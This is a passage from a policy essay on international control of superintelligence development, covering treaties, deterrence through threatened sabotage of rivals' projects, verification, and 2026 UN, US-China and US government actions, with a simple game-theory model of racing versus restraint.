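An agency's founders could give it almost any role. One that set standards, like the aviation agency, would need little power. One that did research would mostly need money, and Finlay cites the physics laboratory CERN as proof that countries can work together on expensive science for decades. An inspectorate would need access to secret projects, which states are least willing to give. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI" that would lead the development of advanced AI, but say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

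They also reject a national project, arguing that China could see it by satellite and would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate China or lose control of the result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the United States could lose a race, provoke a conflict that turned nuclear, or lose control of what it had built. It adds that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence so far.

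A treaty could limit the size of training runs, the speed of AI R&D automation or something else that inspectors can measure. A ban on superintelligence is simpler to explain and leaves most useful AI alone, but it is harder to apply. Perhaps nobody will be sure that a system exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work until it has been built, and by then the ban has failed. The ban would therefore have to forbid some earlier step, which in practice would make it a treaty with a particularly strict limit.

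An agreement among a few states could be quicker to reach than a worldwide treaty. The United States and China have nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them might achieve most of what a worldwide treaty would. An agreement among allies, such as the G7 countries, would be easier to reach but less useful because it would leave out China. Neither kind of agreement would settle who may speak for everyone else.

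Deterrence needs the least agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. The threats escalate from spying to secret tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because a data centre above ground is easy to hit. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

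In the two-state game, deterrence works by making racing less valuable. At a risk of 10%, racing alone is worth 8. If a disabled project is worth nothing, a chance above three in eight that the rival would disable it lowers the value of racing below 5, and holding back becomes the better choice. Deterrence works even on a government that thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe, as long as the chance that its rival would disable the project is above one half.

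The calculation leaves out the damage a war would do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably delay AI without stopping it. If projects became hard to hack or sabotage, each side could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that no state bombs a data centre that was only running a shopping service. These measures would make deterrence depend on agreements much like those it was supposed to replace.

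### Cheating, abuse of power and lost benefits

The most common objection to a treaty is that states would cheat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign a safety agreement and continue in secret, through classified programmes or private companies. Governments also reverse policies, as when a new US administration revoked a 2023 order that required companies to share safety details of powerful models. Hendrycks and colleagues think that without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. They add that military planners want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid.

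Verification has to be quick, though it doesn't have to be perfect. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have an 85% chance of catching one that takes 18 months, but only a 47% chance if it takes six. An intelligence explosion would give inspectors less time, so inspections would have to improve as AI did. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that an AI could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the code broke the rules, which would protect the rival's secrets. Nobody can yet rely on such a system, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI.

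Many people also fear a body powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere. Its officials could favour their own countries, or governments could use it to keep advanced AI from their opponents. Hendrycks and colleagues report that opponents of controls on AI chips similarly argue that these could concentrate power and lead to a single world government.

This is a strong objection to an agency that commands, but it is weaker if the agency only inspects, because inspectors can report a breach and leave the response to governments. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. If using one required several states to act together, no single government could use it against the rest. Such limits would not stop the leading states from using a treaty to protect their lead, much as the nuclear powers have kept their weapons while asking others not to build any. But doing nothing could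 also concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with sole control of superintelligence might establish a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove.

Restraint would also deprive people of whatever benefits AI would have brought in the meantime. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity's existence. They reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their reply answers the claim that governments should do nothing until the evidence is in, but it doesn't show that a ban would do more good than harm. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest measure that works.

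The two-state game suggests a better reply. If a treaty blocked so much useful AI that joint restraint was worth only 3 to each state, each would be tempted to cheat at any risk below 35%. If it allowed nearly all useful AI, so that joint restraint was worth 8, neither would be tempted at any risk above 10%. Negotiators who want a treaty to last therefore have a practical reason to restrict as little as possible and share the benefits of what they allow.

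### The record of governments and the UN

The United Nations has come closest to creating an agency, but its work so far is limited to study and discussion. All 193 member states backed the resolution that created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to use, which is essentially the Collingridge dilemma. The panel also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

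The panel could help give rivals a shared estimate of the risk, but both sides would have to trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that the panel must stay scientifically independent but relevant enough for governments to use. A fuller report is due in 2027, and preparations for a second Dialogue have begun.

A group of former presidents of the UN General Assembly has asked for much more. In 2025 the group, called the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, published an expert report on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The report recommended a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency, but the council can't adopt any of these itself.

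States have already agreed on one legally binding AI treaty, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and requires its parties to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. It doesn't specifically address the risk of extinction, so it doesn't show that states will agree on binding rules for superintelligence.

The main calls for a ban or a slowdown have come from outside government. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which Hinton and Bengio signed along with tens of thousands of others, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

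In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican and adopted what became known as the Rome Declaration. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that no government should permit fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, unless someone can monitor and halt it. It also calls for a coordinated slowdown with verification, benefit sharing, and a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems. The rule on self-improvement addresses the problem of where to draw the line, since it applies before a superintelligence exists. But the people who adopted the declaration did not represent states, and it is not binding.

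The closest thing to a joint AI arrangement between the two leading powers began in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year.

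The game assumed evenly matched rivals, and a large lead can change the result. At a risk of 10%, a state that believes it has a 90% chance of winning would expect about 5.4 if both sides raced and only 5 if both held back. It would therefore refuse a treaty even if it knew its rival would comply. It would change its mind only if persuaded that its lead is smaller than it thinks or the danger greater.

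The American government has mostly chosen voluntary measures at home. The June executive order asked companies for early access to new models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. In September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and board oversight. The accord acknowledges that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law.

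Safety work inside companies might not slow a race. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every laboratory raises the share of its capacity devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. Coordinating on slower research cuts it to about 6%, without any increase in the safety share.

The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June were enforceable and reached across borders, since such controls restrict who may receive a technology abroad. But they were not collective, because one government imposed and lifted them on its own. They show that a state can act quickly against a model it considers dangerous without other states having a say.

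In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force's purposes include keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans. In November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

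| Act | Attention | Preparation | Binding collective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Yes | Only by informing governments | No |
| Council of Presidents' report | Yes | Yes | Recommended |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Yes | Not addressed | Demanded, with no method of enforcement |
| Rome Declaration | Yes | Yes | Demanded in part |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Yes | A little | No |
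| June executive order | Yes | Yes, voluntary | No |
| US export controls | Yes | Yes, by force of law | Binding but not collective |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes, voluntary | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | Possibly, after it reports | No |
| Trump's remarks in November | Yes | Careful management | Rejected |

The task force has 120 days to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Congress could pass such a law without waiting for any other country, and the law would give American negotiators better information to offer if China agreed to do the same.
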